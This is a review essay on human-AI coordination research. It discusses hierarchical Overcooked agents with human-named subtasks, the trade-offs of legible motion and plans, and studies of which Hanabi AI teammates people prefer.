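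*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write two sets of if-then rules, called trees. One tree predicts what the partner is doing, and the other chooses what the agent should do. Both work with subtasks that people would recognise, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. The language model revises the rules after practice games, but in the final games the agent runs them as ordinary code, without the language model.

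The researchers compared three versions:

- In the full version, the action rules use the prediction. If a soup is ready and the agent expects the person to deliver it, the agent can fetch onions for the next one.
- In the second version, the language model writes both trees, but the action rules ignore the prediction. Thinking about the partner can still influence the rules that the language model writes.
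- The third version has no prediction tree at all.

In games with 20 volunteers, most of them new to Overcooked, the full version had the highest average score in all five kitchens, followed by the second version and then the third. Both steps therefore seem to help the AI play with people. However, some of the differences were not significant, and each comparison involved few people because the researchers divided the volunteers between kitchens.

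With artificial partners, the second version beat the third in all ten combinations of kitchen and starting position, but the full version did worse than the second in six of the ten, mostly by small margins. Zhang and colleagues suggest that acting on a prediction is less reliable when the partner is hard to predict. This makes sense, because a wrong prediction can do harm only if the agent acts on it. For example, an agent might fetch onions because it expects its partner to deliver the soup. If the partner does something else, nobody delivers the soup. A cautious agent would act on a prediction only when it had good reason to trust the prediction.

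### When both partners adapt

Klein, Woods and colleagues wrote that agents should conform to people's needs rather than make people conform to the agents. But they also warned in 2004 that adaptable agents might be harder to predict, so a designer who follows their advice may end up with a less predictable agent.

Suppose a person and an agent meet head-on in Coordination Ring. Each can turn round or hold its course, and they get moving in the same direction only if exactly one turns. If the person turns with probability p and the agent with probability q, the chance of this is

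P(resolved) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

An agent that always turns resolves 90% of its encounters with a stubborn person who turns only 10% of the time, but only 10% with an obliging person who turns 90% of the time. With the obliging person, it would do much better to hold its course. The agent therefore has to identify which kind of person it is dealing with, even as that person's behavior changes.

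If both partners turn at the first few meetings, they keep running into each other on the far side of the loop. Each learns that the other gives way, so at the next meeting both hold their course and get stuck. If they then conclude that the other is stubborn, both turn again. Each has learned correctly from past meetings, but the lesson is out of date because the other was learning too.

A frozen partner can react to events during a game but does not learn from one game to the next, so training with frozen partners does not prepare an agent for people who do. Strouse and colleagues froze the partners so that the agent would learn to follow a person's lead. But people also learn to follow the agent. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, they learned to keep clear of a self-play agent that did not change its route. If such people were paired with a more accommodating agent, each side could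 try to follow the other.

Researchers know that people adapt to AI partners, but often treat this as a complication. Sarkar and colleagues cite it as a reason they could not build artificial test partners for Overcooked and needed real people. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) uses simulated people instead, partly to keep users' adaptation to the agent from confounding the results. That is reasonable for a study of how to model human behaviour, but it leaves out people's half of the learning that the 2004 warning is about.

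The experiments with real people give some evidence against a strong version of the warning, that adaptation usually confuses people, because the agent that participants rated as most adaptable was also the least frustrating. However, these participants played only one short game with each agent. Kang and colleagues' 40 participants played 35 one-minute games each, but these were spread across seven kinds of agent and five kitchens, and participants did not know which kind they were playing with. People in such experiments have little time to form expectations about an agent, so they have little chance to notice when it stops meeting them. The warning concerns operators who work with the same system for much longer.

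An agent that adapts can also be harder or easier to predict, depending on how people predict it. If an agent always uses the same pot, people can learn that habit after a few soups. To predict the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent's choice of pot from its past choices, a person would have to know the agent's estimate of their skill. Someone who instead considers what a sensible cook would do may predict the choice quite well, because filling the pot that needs one more onion is sensible when the other cook is a beginner. In a hallway, the robot that adapted to the walker also signalled which side it would take, so people did not have to work out its choice.

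A team can score well because the agent anticipates the person, because the person anticipates the agent, or because each cook stays out of the other's way, and the score does not show which. Ratings of adaptability measure how well the agent responds to the person. One participant in Sarkar and colleagues' study wrote that CoMeDi "adapted to my moves like he can see into the future". The participant was praising the agent's foresight, but we cannot tell from the comment whether the participant could predict what the agent would do.

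Kang and colleagues came closer by counting collisions, or times when one cook blocked the other's attempt to move. Their agent had the fewest collisions per soup delivered, and participants agreed most strongly that they and this agent "coordinated well as a team". A collision suggests that someone's prediction failed, but it doesn't show whose. Collisions per soup also fall when a team delivers more soup, even if the number of collisions stays the same.

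The questionnaire for Cross-Environment Co-Play included the statement "The agent was consistent in its actions", but consistency is not among the advantages the paper highlights. Even a high rating would be hard to interpret, because an agent can consistently do something nobody expected. An agent that sensibly changes its plan may also seem inconsistent.

A direct test of the 2004 warning would have people make predictions, as in Fisac and colleagues' online experiment. Cross-Environment Co-Play already measures how often its agent correctly predicts whether a person will move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Researchers could pause the game at random moments and have the person make the same prediction about the agent. They could repeat this over many games, with one agent that adapts and one that does not. If people's predictions improved with the non-adaptive agent but not with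 the adaptive one, the warning would be right, even if the adaptive agent's team served more soup.

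## Giving an agent the subtasks people use

An agent that changes its plans may still be easy to follow if its partner recognises each step. A cook who sees a colleague put down an onion and turn towards the dishes can guess what the colleague will do next without knowing the exact path they will take. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, Stéphane Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues argue that people coordinate quickly with strangers because they already divide jobs into the same parts. They therefore built the way people divide the task into their Overcooked agent, HA2 (Hierarchical Ad Hoc Agents).

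In one example, a kitchen has a long counter in the middle. An agent holding an onion can carry it around the counter to the pot, which earns a moderate score with almost any partner. It can also leave the onion on the counter for its partner, which is faster but fails if the partner ignores it. A conventional agent uses a single network to make both this choice and every small decision about where to step, while HA2 separates the two kinds of decision.

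### How HA2 makes a decision

A cook in Overcooked uses the "interact" action for everything except moving and standing still. The researchers listed every result this action can have, and each result became a subtask:

- **Picking up:** an onion or a dish, from a dispenser or a counter, or a soup, from a pot or a counter.
- **Putting down:** an onion, in a pot or on a counter, or a dish or a soup, on a counter.
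- **Serving:** delivering a soup.

These make eleven subtasks, and a twelfth option, "unknown", covers everything else.

HA2 has two policies. The Manager looks at the kitchen, o, and gives each subtask, z, a probability. The Worker chooses the action, a, that carries out the selected subtask. Together they form an ordinary policy:

P(a | o) = Σ P_Manager(z | o) · P_Worker(a | o, z), summed over all subtasks z

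The Worker practises one subtask at a time. Each attempt ends when the Worker interacts with something or runs out of time. The Worker earns +1 for the right result and −1 for anything else, plus small bonuses for using a counter that saves steps and for adding an onion to the fuller of two pots. The Manager learns by playing with a partner and earns 20 points for each soup the team serves.

Suppose the agent is holding an onion. One pot contains two onions, another is empty, and the partner is standing by the dishes. Fixed rules first remove the impossible subtasks, such as picking up a dish with full hands. This leaves putting the onion in a pot, putting it on a counter, and "unknown". The Manager might give these probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 (invented figures) and select the first. The program then marks both pots on the Worker's map, since neither is full. Because of the bonus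 in its training, the Worker takes one step toward the pot with two onions.

At the next time step, the Manager chooses again. If the partner is now in the way, the Manager may select the counter instead, and the Worker will turn round. Otherwise, the Worker keeps going until it reaches the pot and adds the onion. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that the agent learned faster and scored higher when the Manager chose again at every step, although this means the agent is committed to each choice for only one step.

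### Results with agents, people and altered kitchens

To measure the benefit of the two levels, the researchers compared two versions of HA2 with "flat" agents, which have no levels. One version and its flat counterpart practised with a model of human play, and the other pair practised with a Fictitious Co-Play pool. Each agent trained for 48 hours on the same type of processor, then played with three unfamiliar partners: a self-play agent, a human proxy and an agent that acted at random. The table gives the average scores.

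| Kitchen | Human model: flat | Human model: HA2 | Fictitious Co-Play: flat | Fictitious Co-Play: HA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 200 | 278 | 211 | 294 |
| Coordination Ring | 79 | 133 | 139 | 148 |
| Counter Circuit | 17 | 91 | 74 | 100 |
| Cramped Room | 143 | 178 | 184 | 186 |
| Forced Coordination | 73 | 78 | 57 | 58 |
| Average | 103 | 152 | 133 | 157 |

On average, HA2 scored 47.9% more than the flat agent trained with a human model and 18.0% more than the one trained by Fictitious Co-Play. It beat both in every kitchen, but in two kitchens it beat the Fictitious Co-Play agent by less than two points. All the agents were within 2% of their best performance by halfway through training, so training the flat agents longer would probably not have helped them much.

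The researchers then ran two studies with people, one for each pair of agents. Participants played two 80-second rounds in every kitchen, one with HA2 and one with its flat counterpart. After excluding incomplete sessions and rounds in which people did very little, the researchers had 47 participants in the first study and 24 in the second. In both studies, teams with HA2 scored significantly higher overall. The gains were significant in Asymmetric Advantages, Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. In the other two kitchens, people playing with the flat agents already came closer to the best human pairs' scores, which left less room for improvement.

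People preferred HA2 to the agent trained on human play in 57.7% of comparisons, and to the Fictitious Co-Play agent in 65.3%. They rated it more understandable, more intelligent and more cooperative than either. In the second study, they also trusted it more and found it more helpful in adapting to the task.

In a final test, the researchers swapped two tiles in each kitchen. They had no trained partners for the altered kitchens, so each agent played with a copy of itself. The flat agents averaged 11 and 9 points, while the matching versions of HA2 averaged 112 and 127.

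This shows that HA2 handles a changed kitchen much better, but it is weak evidence about cooperation, because no agent had to play with an unfamiliar partner. HA2 also had help that the flat agents lacked, because the program marks where the Worker can complete its subtask, and those marks are correct wherever the tiles are. Even so, HA2 mostly failed in the altered version of Forced Coordination, where it averaged 17 and 21 points and its results varied widely between training runs.

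### Do people need to share the subtasks?

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues conclude that shared task structures are critical for agents that work with people. But HA2 may do well because the subtasks make Overcooked easier to learn, whether or not its partner uses them.

The scores with artificial partners support this second explanation. An agent that acts at random has no subtasks to share, and a self-play agent may not divide the work as people do. Yet HA2 beat its flat counterparts by at least 18.0% with the artificial partners and by at least 18.3% with people. If sharing subtasks were the main benefit, we would expect a clearly larger gain with people. The comparison is rough because the human proxy imitates people and two of the kitchens left human teams little room to improve.

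The researchers describe a benefit that does not depend on sharing subtasks with people. A flat agent can pick up strange habits from its practice partners, such as waiting to add an onion until the partner stands on a particular square and faces a particular way. HA2 is less likely to do so, because the Worker gets no reward for its partner's behaviour and the Manager does not control individual steps. The Worker's bonuses also guide it towards cooking well, which would be useful with any partner.

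Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the source of such gains in four tasks where a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze or push blocks. The hierarchical agents did well and the flat ones made hardly any progress, although in theory an agent that can see everything relevant does not need a hierarchy. Summing over the subtasks in HA2's formula leaves a rule for choosing actions, which a single network could also learn.

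The researchers then trained a flat "shadow" agent on the experience that a hierarchical agent had collected. With a suitable setting for delayed rewards, the shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical one in three of the four tasks. Most of the benefit of hierarchy had therefore come from exploration, because the hierarchical agent tried more useful things.

HA2 may benefit in the same way. If it picks a subtask at random, it may fetch a dish, whereas a series of random steps usually achieves nothing. However, the robots worked alone, while an Overcooked agent has a partner whose habits it cannot see. The theoretical argument therefore applies less directly, and the shadow experiment would have to be repeated with partners.

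### Hierarchies that nobody named

*A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration* (Loo, Gong and Meghjani, 2023) provides another check, because it describes HiPT, a hierarchical agent that isn't given human subtasks. HiPT's upper level selects one of four to six lower-level policies and keeps it for 20 to 40 time steps. These policies have no names, and the agent learns for itself what to use them for. Each is meant to suit a different kind of partner.

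To stop the lower-level policies from all becoming alike, the upper level earns an extra reward when its choice makes a difference:

influence reward = D_KL[P(a | s, z) ‖ P(a | s)]

Here s is the situation and z is the selected policy. D_KL measures how far the action probabilities under z are from the agent's average over all its policies. With two equally likely policies, the reward is 0 if they always act alike, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if one always goes left and the other always goes right. The reward makes the policies distinct, but doesn't make them recognisable to a person.

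In games with 72 people, HiPT averaged 19 points more (about one extra soup per game) than a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had trained with the same partners (p < 0.001). People also preferred HiPT. A hierarchy can therefore help human teams without using subtasks that people would name.

If human subtasks add something beyond that, HA2 should do better than HiPT. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that HA2 scored 165 points to HiPT's 131 when playing with people, and 157 to 134 with a human proxy, after about a fifteenth as many training steps. But they took HiPT's scores from the original HiPT paper, and the two agents played with different people. The agents also differ in their networks and practice partners, not only in their subtasks, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge that they compared whole systems.

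The same method can score very differently in different papers. Fictitious Co-Play's published score with a human proxy was 157, but the version that Loo and colleagues trained averaged about 123 across the five kitchens. That gap is larger than the gap between HA2 and HiPT.

HiPT's own scores have been just as unstable. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) retrained HiPT with 10 million steps instead of a billion. It averaged about 64 points with people, half its published score. With the human proxy, it did worse than Fictitious Co-Play in all five kitchens, although it had done better in all five in the original paper.

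Ahmad and colleagues compared HiPT with their own agent, which also learns unnamed skills. They give a reward much like HiPT's to the lower level, which chooses the actions, and let the agent learn when to drop a skill. Their agent averaged about 95 points with the same 24 people, about 30 more than HiPT. Changing the design of an unnamed hierarchy therefore raised the score by nearly as much as HA2's 34-point lead over HiPT's published score, so that lead does not show that human subtasks were the cause.

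### Ratings are not predictions

The ratings are the most direct evidence that HA2's subtasks help people follow it. But participants only rated how understandable the agent was and were not asked to predict what it would do. In the tea experiment by Dragan and colleagues, people tended to call a robot predictable when it was easy to work with. HA2's higher scores may have raised its ratings in the same way.

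One result counts against this. The agents trained with a human model received better ratings on every question than those trained by Fictitious Co-Play, although they generally scored lower, so people were evidently responding to more than the score. However, different participants rated the two pairs of agents, and each group compared only the two agents in its own pair.

A better experiment would start with three agents that have the same practice partners and the same amount of training:

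1. a flat agent
2. an agent with HA2's subtasks
3. an agent with equally useful subtasks that people would not recognise

The third agent could use learned skills, or a list of subtasks that divides the work at odd points, such as halfway between the onions and the pot. The researchers would adjust it until it scored as well as the second agent with artificial partners. People would then play repeatedly with all three agents, stopping now and then to predict where the agent would be standing three seconds later. Asking them to predict the agent's next subtask instead would give the second agent an unfair advantage.

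If levels help only by making the task easier to learn, people should do equally well with the two hierarchical agents, and better with either than with the flat one. If shared subtasks matter, people should predict the second agent more accurately than the third and score higher with it.

A useful addition would be a flat agent trained to imitate HA2 from its games. People see an agent's movements but not its internal structure, so a flat agent that moved exactly like HA2 would be just as easy to predict. HA2's subtasks can help its partner only if they affect how HA2 moves, or if HA2 tells its partner what they are.

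### Telling people the current subtask

Mateus Levi Simões Fernandes and Alberto Sardinha tried the second option in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*. They kept HA2's original Worker, trained a new Manager for Counter Circuit by self-play, and turned the Manager's choices into short messages.

In a pilot with eight graduate students, the agent reported the Manager's choice at every time step. The students could not keep up, because the choice often changed even when the agent's behavior was steady. In the final version, the agent gave a message only when the person was in its way, when it was about to do something essential for a soup, after a long walk, or when its subtask changed. It waited at least six seconds between messages.

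Thirty-eight people then played four games each. Fourteen received no messages, fourteen read them at the bottom of the screen, and ten heard them in a synthetic voice. Teams averaged 114 points with messages and 125 without, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.14). With so few participants, the study could reliably detect only large effects. Most participants were also experienced gamers, who may have worked out what the agent was doing without the messages.

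People who received messages improved faster, by 9.3 points per game compared with 4.6 for the others, though the difference was not significant either (p = 0.09). Based on these rates and the averages, they started about 18 points behind the others and finished about four behind. The messages may have helped them learn how the agent behaved. They may also have been distracting at first and become easier to ignore.

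The clearest effect was on how people felt about their partner. People rated the strength of their working bond with the agent on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.2 for those who heard the messages, 4.3 for those who read them, and 4.7 for those who received none. The voice group's average was significantly lower than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

One participant who read the messages complained that, in the last two games, the agent would announce one task and then do a different one. Each message was accurate when the agent gave it. But the Manager chooses again at every step, so the agent may switch tasks a fraction of a second after saying "I'm going to get a dish", which a person naturally takes as a commitment. Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that the voice made these broken commitments impossible to miss, whereas some people hardly noticed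 the text. They add that the quality of the synthetic voice varied between browsers and may also have put people off.

Their results suggest that naming a subtask helps a partner predict the agent only if the agent usually finishes it. HA2's subtasks have names, but it isn't committed to finishing them, while HiPT keeps to its choice for at least 20 steps but has no name for it. Fernandes and Sardinha propose a Manager that commits to a plan for longer. They also want it to have a model of the human, so that it could respond to the person's mistakes as well as describe its own actions. Longer commitment might lower the score, though, because HA2 scored higher when its Manager could change course at every step.

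### Why build in human subtasks?

An agent can use a readable task representation to announce its plans, and people can use it to correct the agent. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) gave an Overcooked agent a small decision tree that selects an action, such as getting an onion, based on facts about the kitchen. They divided 50 people into five groups of ten, and everyone played four games in each of two kitchens.

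People who saw the tree between games did no better than people who played with the same agent and never saw it. But the simplified trees had only two or three possible endings, so there was not much to learn from them. A third group, which could edit the tree between games, scored significantly higher than both other groups in one kitchen, where the cooks could work separately but earned more by combining ingredients. Editing gave no significant advantage in the other kitchen.

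Not everyone could make good use of the editor. People who already knew about decision trees improved more in the kitchen where editing helped, and ratings of how easy the editor was to use varied widely. Paleja and colleagues' readable agents also reached lower scores in training than a neural network did.

A program can make corrections too. The language model in the study by Zhang and colleagues reads a record of the practice game, looks for the if-then rule that caused the problem, and rewrites only that rule. The rule might have predicted the partner wrongly, for example, or sent the agent for a dish too early. In four of the five kitchens, the revised agent scored higher than a version that kept its first set of rules. A person auditing the agent could trace a mistake in the same way. HA2 is harder to inspect because neural networks choose between its named subtasks, and Aroca-Ouellette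 and colleagues warn that its apparent transparency could lead people to trust it too much.

### The case against human subtasks

Building human subtasks takes work. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had to write the list of subtasks, the rules that exclude impossible choices, and separate training environments for the Manager and the Worker. The work is unusually easy in Overcooked because the "interact" action marks the end of every subtask, a marker that a nurse's shift or a software project lacks. Language models can do some of this work. Zhang and colleagues' model writes the rules, but the researchers still define the available actions by hand and supply the program that turns them into movements.

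People also divide the same job differently. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, the person who dislikes onions cooks only with tomatoes, which are not on HA2's list. A designer could easily add them, but choosing the right level of detail is harder. One participant in the explanation study felt that the agent cooperated but that they could not really coordinate with it, and wanted to divide the tasks with it. If one cook filled the pots while the other served, for example, that division would last through many of HA2's subtasks, and HA2 has no way to represent or announce it.

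Even recordings of people capture only the strategies those particular people used. Paleja and colleagues showed this in Coordination Ring with an agent from Carroll and colleagues that had trained with a model of human play. The human partner tried to pass ingredients across the counter, a sensible way to minimize walking. The agent froze for about 80% of the remaining game, and the team scored nothing.

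A more basic objection is that human categories may exclude better ways of working. HA2's list rules out little in Overcooked, because a cook can change the kitchen only by interacting with something. The list allows any sequence of pick-ups and deliveries, though its only subtask that covers stepping aside to let a partner pass is "unknown". In a more open-ended job, a list written by people would leave out whatever they hadn't thought of. For example, HiPT learns a different way of playing for each kind of partner, which is useful, but few people would include that in a list of kitchen tasks.

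An alternative is to leave the agent as it is and help people predict it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a separate network on records of an agent's past games. During play, the network predicted the agent's next three actions, which appeared on screen as arrows and icons. The agent could still use any strategy it had learned.

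Eighty-seven people played with a self-play agent and a Fictitious Co-Play agent. One group saw real forecasts, another saw random ones, and a third saw none. Real forecasts raised scores in four of the five kitchens, and people reported that they could predict their partner better. Random forecasts had no such benefit, so the improvement came from the content of the forecasts. In the fifth kitchen, most teams had one cook filling pots and the other serving, and their paths hardly crossed, so there was little to predict.

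In these games, the network correctly predicted between 60% and 82% of the self-play agent's actions, depending on the kitchen, and between 77% and 87% of the Fictitious Co-Play agent's. It was usually less accurate with people than with artificial partners, probably because people created situations it had not seen.

Three arrows can show which way an agent will go around a counter, but the person still has to work out what it will do there. Wang and colleagues suggest that a future version could display the agent's current goal instead. That version would need names for goals that people understand, and someone would again have to decide how to divide up the task.

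## What legibility costs and what people prefer

An agent that has to reveal its plans through its behaviour may have to give up some of its fastest methods, which it could keep if its forecasts appeared on a screen. A robot arm, for example, takes a slower path when it swings wide to show which cup it is reaching for. Separating the agent's own efficiency, the team's result and the person's preference helps in judging whether the loss of speed is worthwhile.

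An invented example shows how the three can diverge. A robot and a person pack boxes together in rounds. With the robot's fast method, the team packs 10 boxes in a round if the person anticipates the robot's next move, and 4 if the person does not and they get in each other's way. With a more legible method, which takes the robot longer, the team packs 9 or 4. Suppose people anticipate the fast method 60% of the time and the legible one 90% of the time. The averages are:

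Fast: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6

Legible: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5

The robot is less efficient with the legible method than with the fast one, but the team packs more boxes. With practice, the fast method can become the better one for the team. The team packs equally many boxes with either method once people anticipate the fast one 75% of the time, and if they eventually reached 90%, the team would average 9.4 boxes with it.

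Neither average measures which method a person prefers to work with. Some people might still choose the legible robot after the fast one began to outperform it, because the legible robot's movements take less concentration to follow. Others might find its detours irritating from the start.

### What legible plans cost the agent

*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) measured an agent's loss of efficiency without involving people. It used nine standard test problems for planning software, such as delivering packages and stacking blocks. In each, a simulated observer had to work out which of four possible goals the agent was pursuing.

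The observer considers how sensible the agent's actions would be for each goal:

R = (length of the shortest plan) / (length of the shortest plan that includes the observed actions)

R is 1 if the actions belong to a shortest plan for the goal, and it falls as the detour gets longer. The probability of the actions, given the goal, is proportional to exp(R/τ), where a smaller τ makes the observer more sensitive to detours. Suppose two equally likely goals each take at least 10 actions. The agent's first few actions fit a 10-action plan for the first goal, but any plan for the second goal that includes them takes at least 14. R is then 1 for the first goal and 10/14, or about 0.71, for the second. If τ is 0.2, the observer gives the first goal a probability of about 0.81.

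To find a legible plan, the researchers had ordinary planning software produce up to 200 different plans for the true goal. They averaged each plan's legibility over all its steps, subtracted a penalty for length, and chose the plan with the highest score. The table shows the legibility and length of the chosen plans relative to the shortest plans, so 1.30 means 30% more legible or 30% longer.

| Problem | No penalty: legibility | No penalty: length | Small penalty: legibility | Small penalty: length |
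|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Satellite | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Lifts | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The extra length needed to make a plan more legible depends heavily on the task. On the campus problem, the agent became 32% more legible with plans only 10% longer. On the grid, it took 35% more steps to become 3% more legible. Without a penalty, the agent could also keep raising its score in some problems by repeating loops of extra actions, and its block-stacking plans grew to more than six times the shortest length. A person watching such a plan might decide that the robot had broken down, but the observer model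 allows for only the four goals.

A small penalty removed most of the waste in logistics and kept a useful part of the gain. A penalty ten times as large left almost no gain in any problem. Searching through more plans increased legibility but also made the chosen plans longer. When the researchers raised the number of plans from 50 to 200 without a penalty, the average legibility ratio rose from 1.31 to 1.54, and the average length ratio rose from 1.36 to 2.09.

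How much legibility a longer plan gains also depends on what the observer can see. The researchers repeated the tests with observers who missed some of the agent's actions and details. When 80% of this information was missing, the most legible logistics plans were only 15% more legible than the shortest ones but still 44% longer. On the grid, the most legible plans were 12% more legible than the shortest ones and more than two and a half times as long.

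An agent may also go to extra trouble that its partner does not know about. In one of the researchers' examples, a scout robot searches a building while a commander follows it on a map. The robot's sensors detect obstacles that the map does not show. To make clear which room it is heading for, the robot avoids moving towards the other rooms, even though it must cross some obstacles to do so. The commander sees a clear route on the map and has no reason to think it was difficult.

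### How much legibility is enough?

Persiani and Hellström (2026) ran another simulation in *The Mirror Agent Model*, gradually increasing the importance of legibility to see what the agent gained and lost. The agent had to pass through tunnels containing obstacles and coloured patches. The researchers trained a separate policy for each colour to keep the agent on that colour as much as possible. A simulated observer had to infer which policy the agent was following.

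Normally, the agent chooses the action with the highest Q, its estimate of the total reward that will follow. The legible version adds a second term:

Q_legible = Q + α · log P(true policy | situation, action)

Here α is the weight on legibility. Suppose, with invented figures, that action A has a Q of 10 and leads the observer to give the true policy a probability of 0.5, while action B has a Q of 9.5 and raises that probability to 0.9. The second term favours B by 0.59α, so the agent chooses B when α exceeds about 0.85.

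| Weight α | Legibility score | Tunnels completed without hitting an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 87% |

Most of the gain in legibility came from raising the weight from 0 to 1, which added 0.18 to the score and increased failures from 1% to 5%. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 0.03, while failures rose to 13%. The agent revealed its policy mainly by avoiding the other colours, since its reward from its own colour hardly changed.

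Liu and colleagues found a similar levelling-off with people. In their system, a user and a robot steer together, and the program mixes their commands:

movement = β · user's command + (1 − β) · robot's command

The user's share, β, starts at 0.6 and can fall to 0.2 as the robot becomes more confident about the user's goal and gets closer to it. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

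In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring objects with a robot that gave legibility no, medium or high weight. The program stopped halfway so that participants could say whether the robot had understood them and which object it had inferred. Participants later rated the robot on two ten-point scales.

| Measure | No weight | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People saw that the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
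| People identified the object it had inferred | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| How intuitive its behaviour was | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| How well they collaborated | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Without legible movement, people did little better than chance at identifying which of the two objects the robot had inferred. The medium weight almost eliminated their mistakes and greatly reduced their joystick use, and the high weight did not reduce joystick use significantly further. People found the robot with the high weight more intuitive, but they did not feel that they collaborated with it any better, and some found it too assertive.

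Liu and colleagues then had 15 people use a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes placed 8 centimetres apart. Legible movement increased the average time by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds, but people's control effort fell by 27% and their average rating of the collaboration rose from 5.3 to 8.2. The extra time may be worthwhile for the people with motor impairments for whom the researchers designed the arm, but not on a production line.

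Time is an incomplete measure of the benefits of legibility. In the tea experiment, legible motion did not save a significant amount of time overall, but it may have let people watch the arm less closely.

The researchers did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. A legible movement towards the wrong object should make the mistake easier to notice. But the robot may control up to 80% of the movement by then, so the mistake could be harder to correct. The experiments also used only two objects.

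### Scores and preferences in Hanabi

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) tested whether people prefer the partner that helps them score the most points, as designers often assume. Each of the 29 participants, most of whom had experience with the game, played three games with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and three with an Other-Play agent, without knowing which was which.

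The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable. Three participants scored 24 out of 25 in at least one game with Other-Play, but all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

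Most of the difference came from experienced players. The ten less experienced players rated the two agents about equally, while the other 19 rated Other-Play much lower. The researchers suggest that experts usually decide what to do by recognising familiar situations, which stops working when their partner plays in an unfamiliar way. After the agent had ignored several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some participants reported little mental effort with Other-Play because they had given up trying to work with it.

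The study compared only two agents, so it could not show whether people dislike learned agents in general or just this one. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) therefore tested eight agents with 241 people in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. Each person played four games with each of two agents, and the researchers analysed the last three. Participants earned a dollar for every point of their average score, which gave them a good reason to value a partner that helped them score.

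The learned agents that received some of the highest teamwork ratings had trained with off-belief learning, which prevents them from building private codes. People can therefore prefer a learned partner to one with hand-written rules. Unlike in the 2021 study, SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings. This difference may be due to the participants. Of the 241, 148 rated their familiarity with Hanabi below the middle of the scale, and less experienced players had not favoured SmartBot in the earlier study either.

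The researchers then looked for measurements that would predict the teamwork ratings. They took most of these from games between AI agents, so that designers could use them in training without involving people. One of the eight agents chose its moves at random and often distorted the correlations, so the table gives them with and without that agent.

| Measurement | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
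|---|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with other kinds of AI agent | 0.37 | Not significant |
| Variety of actions | Not significant | 0.30 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

Even the score that people achieved with an agent correlated only weakly with how they rated it (0.20), accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Other-Play and a related agent called Any-Play scored highest with other kinds of AI, but people gave them low ratings.

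"Variety of actions" is the entropy of the agent's moves:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x), summed over the 20 possible actions x

Entropy measures how varied an agent's moves are over whole games, not whether a partner can predict each move from the situation. It is zero for an agent that always makes the same move and highest for one that uses every move equally often. A player who gives hints, plays cards and discards them when each is sensible is both varied and easy to predict, whereas always discarding would make a player perfectly predictable but useless. The positive correlation between entropy and ratings therefore does not necessarily mean that people like unpredictable partners. Agents whose moves depended more on the state of the game also received higher ratings, which fits this explanation.

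Discarding a card that the agent knows it could play is different, because playing it would be better at that moment whatever the partner does. With the random agent excluded, each extra percentage point of such discards was associated with a drop of about 9 points on the 35-point teamwork scale. However, none of the remaining agents made these discards in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the 9-point figure extrapolates far beyond the observed rates.

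More direct evidence comes from a button in the game that people could press whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. Of the agent's plays that people flagged, 43% used cards that the agent's information already showed would not fit. Of the discards they flagged, 13% were cards that this information showed were playable. Most of the flagged discards were therefore not this obvious mistake.

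The correlations also call for caution because each agent has only one average value for the variety of its actions. Without the random agent, the correlation depends on only seven such values, however many people took part. The three off-belief agents had both high ratings and varied actions, so anything else that set them apart from the other four would also correlate with the ratings, whether or not people cared about it.

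The teamwork rating sums six answers, including how much people agreed that "the bot is predictable" and that they understood its intentions. The study therefore shows which agents people found to be good and understandable teammates, but it cannot separate liking an agent from believing it is predictable.

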